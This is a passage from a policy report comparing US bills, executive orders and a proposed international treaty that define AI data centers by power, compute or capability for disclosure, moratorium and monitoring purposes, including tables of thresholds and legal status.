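- backup generators, their fuel and how long they ran;
- rules on how far the buildings must stand from the edge of the property.

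The list does not include computing power or the number or type of chips, but the reports would make computing power easier to estimate. They would include peak demand and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Dividing peak demand by power usage effectiveness gives a rough value for the equipment's power, which Epoch AI now has to infer from cooling units in satellite images. The type of chip would remain unknown, and by the conversion above, the estimate of computing power differs by a factor of about 2.2 between H100s and GB200s.

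Warner's bill, which covers water and electricity, would also require the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency to publish the reports. If it passed, the public would learn more about the largest AI sites than it did from the 2023 order, because BIS has to keep its survey answers confidential.

The bill separately defines an "AI data center" for tax purposes. Companies could no longer use bonus depreciation, which lets them deduct the cost of equipment sooner, for property in such a center. The definition requires at least one graphics processor and at least 20% use for AI, but it doesn't specify whether to measure the 20% in floor space, power or chips. A building with a high enough environmental rating is exempt. There is no minimum size, so a small server room could count as an AI data center without having to disclose anything.

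For the disclosure test, Warner took the definition of "data center" from a 2007 energy law. The definition covers a free-standing structure, or a facility within a larger one, that mainly contains computing equipment. The 2023 order could have used the same definition, which would have favored counting each building separately.

Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed a limit of 50 megawatts in a House bill that mostly concerns energy and water. A bill from Representative Eugene Vindman would have the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, collect data on data centers. A limit of 25 megawatts is below every figure in the conversion table, so it would include any site that uses the chips listed there and exceeds the order's threshold. A limit of 50 megawatts would exclude a cluster of 20,000 GB200s, which reaches 10^20 operations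 per second at 8-bit precision while drawing about 36 megawatts.

### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. The Senate referred it to the same committee as S. 5616.

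Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack. The bill has no threshold in operations per second. The rack test separates AI hardware from most ordinary servers. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack meet it.

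A site needs to meet only one of the two tests, so a site under 20 megawatts can still qualify. A 5-megawatt site that serves a popular chatbot might qualify under the first test.

Sanders's bill has the clearest rule of these texts for adding buildings together. It treats everything on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data center if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate it. Meta's five buildings would clearly be one data center. So would the parts of Prometheus that Meta operates, whoever owns the buildings.

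"Otherwise connected" remains a problem because it could cover sites in distant states linked by a network cable, although its position after "contiguous" and "adjacent" suggests sites that are physically close. Another problem is that either owning or operating is enough, so a landlord's building might count as one data center even if competing companies rent separate halls in it. For a construction ban, at least, it makes sense to regulate the landlord, who decides whether to build.

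The bill would require the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center. The reports would have to cover water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not computing capacity.

### Definitions based on what AI can do

Sanders took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no figure for computing power.

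The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors credit today's models with this ability in their own press release. By the sponsors' account, the bill would therefore already ban those models.

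This is a fair criticism. Under a capability test, a developer cannot know in advance whether a model will "greatly accelerate" research, and the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The lowest limit is in a proposed treaty. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require countries to register and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision, the order's threshold is about 6,300 times as high.

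The gap exists because the two texts have different aims. The order required developers to report information and banned nothing. The proposed agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the order's reporting threshold for models, and require monitoring of runs down to 10^22. It also has to allow for attempts by some governments or companies to cheat.

If the agreement used the order's figure instead, an unregistered cluster just below 10^20 operations per second could complete a prohibited run in about seven hours at 40% utilization. At the same utilization, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years, far longer than any worthwhile run.

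Someone trying to evade the rule could still link many small clusters. A hundred of them, with 1,600 H100s in total, could perform 10^24 operations in about 18 days if the distance between them did not slow them down. Google's training across four regions on links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s suggests that slow connections alone would not prevent this. The proposal therefore counts chips together if they are in the same place or can work together over a network.

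Even the lower limit does not rule out every run that the agreement would monitor, since 16 H100s can reach 10^22 operations in 18 days. A much lower limit would hardly be practical. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and, by the conversion above, need about 25 kilowatts, a thousandth of the limit in Warner's bill. No satellite could pick out such a cluster, so inspectors would have to track the chips themselves.

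This limit would also burden far more owners. Lincoln Laboratory's TX-GAIN, with 632 chips, would be well over it. Such a low limit makes sense only if one accepts the proposal's premise that undetected training could be catastrophic. In a survey of national computing capacity, it would add thousands of small systems but very little information about the total.

### The federal position in December 2026

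The next table compares the main texts. The power limits refer to electricity, so converting them to operations per second requires choosing a chip and a numerical precision.

| Text | Unit and number | What counts together | Purpose | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order's interim definition | 10^20 OP/s | Machines in one datacenter, linked at over 100 Gbit/s | Reports on large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
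| S. 5616 | 10^20 OP/s | Physically co-located machines | Reports of location and owner | Lapsed January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion rule | 790 million units of Total Processing Performance | Chips exported to one country | Export control | BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| July 2025 order | Over 100 MW of new AI load | One "facility" | Permits and funding | In force |
| S. 5054 (Warner) | 25 MW or more | One data center under a 2007 law | Energy and water disclosure | Not enacted |
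| S. 4214 (Sanders) | Over 20 MW plus dense racks or liquid cooling, or any AI use at scale | Connected sites under common control | Halt to construction | Not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capabilities, with no computing figure in the sponsors' summary | Not applicable | Ban on certain AI systems | Not enacted |
| 2025 treaty proposal | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or on a shared network | Monitoring of a training limit | Proposal only |

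Of these, only the July 2025 order has legal force, and a company that wants no federal help can ignore its definition. An American company could therefore own a cluster with ten times the capacity of the old threshold and have no general duty to report that capacity to the federal government. BIS can still send surveys and attach conditions to individual export licenses, but neither creates a standing duty for cluster owners.

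The order's threshold for models has lasted better than its cluster definition. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, like the order, counts both integer and floating-point operations. It has no equivalent of the cluster test.

Congress may still pass a broader law. In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which begins with a title on governing frontier AI. The disclosure, moratorium and superintelligence bills will have to be reintroduced unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
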